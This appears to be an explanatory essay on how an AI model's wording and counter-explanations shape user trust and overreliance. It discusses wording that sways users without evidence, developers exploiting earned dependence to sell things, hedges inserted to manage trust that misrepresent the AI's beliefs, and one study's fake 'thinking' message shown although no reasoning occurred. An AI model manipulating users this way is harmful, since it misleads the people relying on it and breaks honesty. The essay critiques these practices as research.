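People became much better at judging when to rely on the assistant, and did not just rely on it more or less overall. But the wording may not be the cause, because the explanations also contained arguments that people could weigh against what they knew. In a separate test, making people pause for ten seconds also reduced overreliance when trust was high, so slowing down may explain part of the benefit.

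The Llama version also matched its explanations to its accuracy to some extent. It wrote ten separate lines of reasoning for each question and gave the most common answer. It could show a counter-explanation only if at least one of the ten had reached the other answer, so a counter-explanation indicated some uncertainty about the answer.

The comparison has a weakness. Explanations can themselves change people's trust, so the people who reached a low or high level of trust in one group may have differed from those who reached it in the other. When the researchers counted all disagreements in the experiments with the simulated AI, accuracy still improved in nearly every case, but by less.

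These results look much better than those of Bo and colleagues, whose participants answered only four questions, received no feedback and were poor at the LSAT questions. Everyday users are somewhere between the participants in the two studies, since they use an assistant for months but seldom find out whether it was right.

Users also don't rate their trust after every question, so Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer it from the record of each person's answers and the AI's. Their best method had a correlation of only .51 with the ratings and was poor at detecting very low or high trust. They acknowledge that even with a perfect method, arguing against the assistant's answers when trust is high could lead the user to reject correct ones, because high trust is often justified when an assistant is much more accurate than its user.

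### Whether matched wording can still mislead

Even when wording makes people more accurate, one can object that it influences them without giving them evidence. "The shape has a handle" and "The assistant thinks the shape has a handle" give the same reason for calling the shape a cup. If people follow the first 70% of the time and the second 40%, they are responding to how the assistant presents its reason, and a company could use that response to sell them something.

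Matching the wording to the assistant's true accuracy answers much of this objection, because the wording then becomes evidence of whether the advice is right. In the example, advice in embracing language is right 80% of the time and advice in distancing language 30% of the time. Users who knew this would have good reason to treat the two differently, and to a greater degree than they do now. People also respond to a human expert's hesitation, and we don't usually call the expert manipulative for hesitating when unsure.

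However, users usually can't tell whether an assistant's wording is matched. On subjects within its expertise, an assistant that always uses embracing language sounds just like a matched one. The more people learn to depend on the wording, the more they lose if it is wrong. In the example, reversed wording gives 50 × (*e* − *d*), or 15, fewer correct answers than matched wording. If people learned to follow 90% of advice in embracing language and 10% in distancing language, matched wording would give 70 correct answers and reversed wording 30, a difference of 40. A developer could earn this dependence honestly and later exploit it on the few subjects where it had something to sell.

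Wording that matches the assistant's accuracy on average can still mislead in a particular case. The assistant in the example is wrong one time in five within its expertise, and when it is wrong, it may state a false reason as a fact. An explicit statement such as "I'm right about four times in five on questions like this" gives the same information openly, and the user can question it. It might influence people less, though. Numerical scores did not make people more accurate in the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues.

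Adapting explanations to the user's trust is harder to defend on these grounds. When an assistant adds "it is possible that" because the user is too trusting, the phrase doesn't indicate whether the answer is doubtful, but the user will probably think it does. Srinivasan and Thomason reject any use of their method that misrepresents the AI's beliefs and encourage developers to tell users that the assistant is modelling their trust.

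One of their experiments did not meet this standard. When trust was low, the simulated AI showed a message for ten seconds saying it was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning. The message did not improve people's decisions. Their counter-explanations are more defensible, because people can examine the reasons and reject them.

To show that an assistant's wording is honest, a developer could publish how often the assistant is right when it uses each style of wording in each subject. Outside testers could then check those figures, as Artificial Analysis already does for how often assistants guess.
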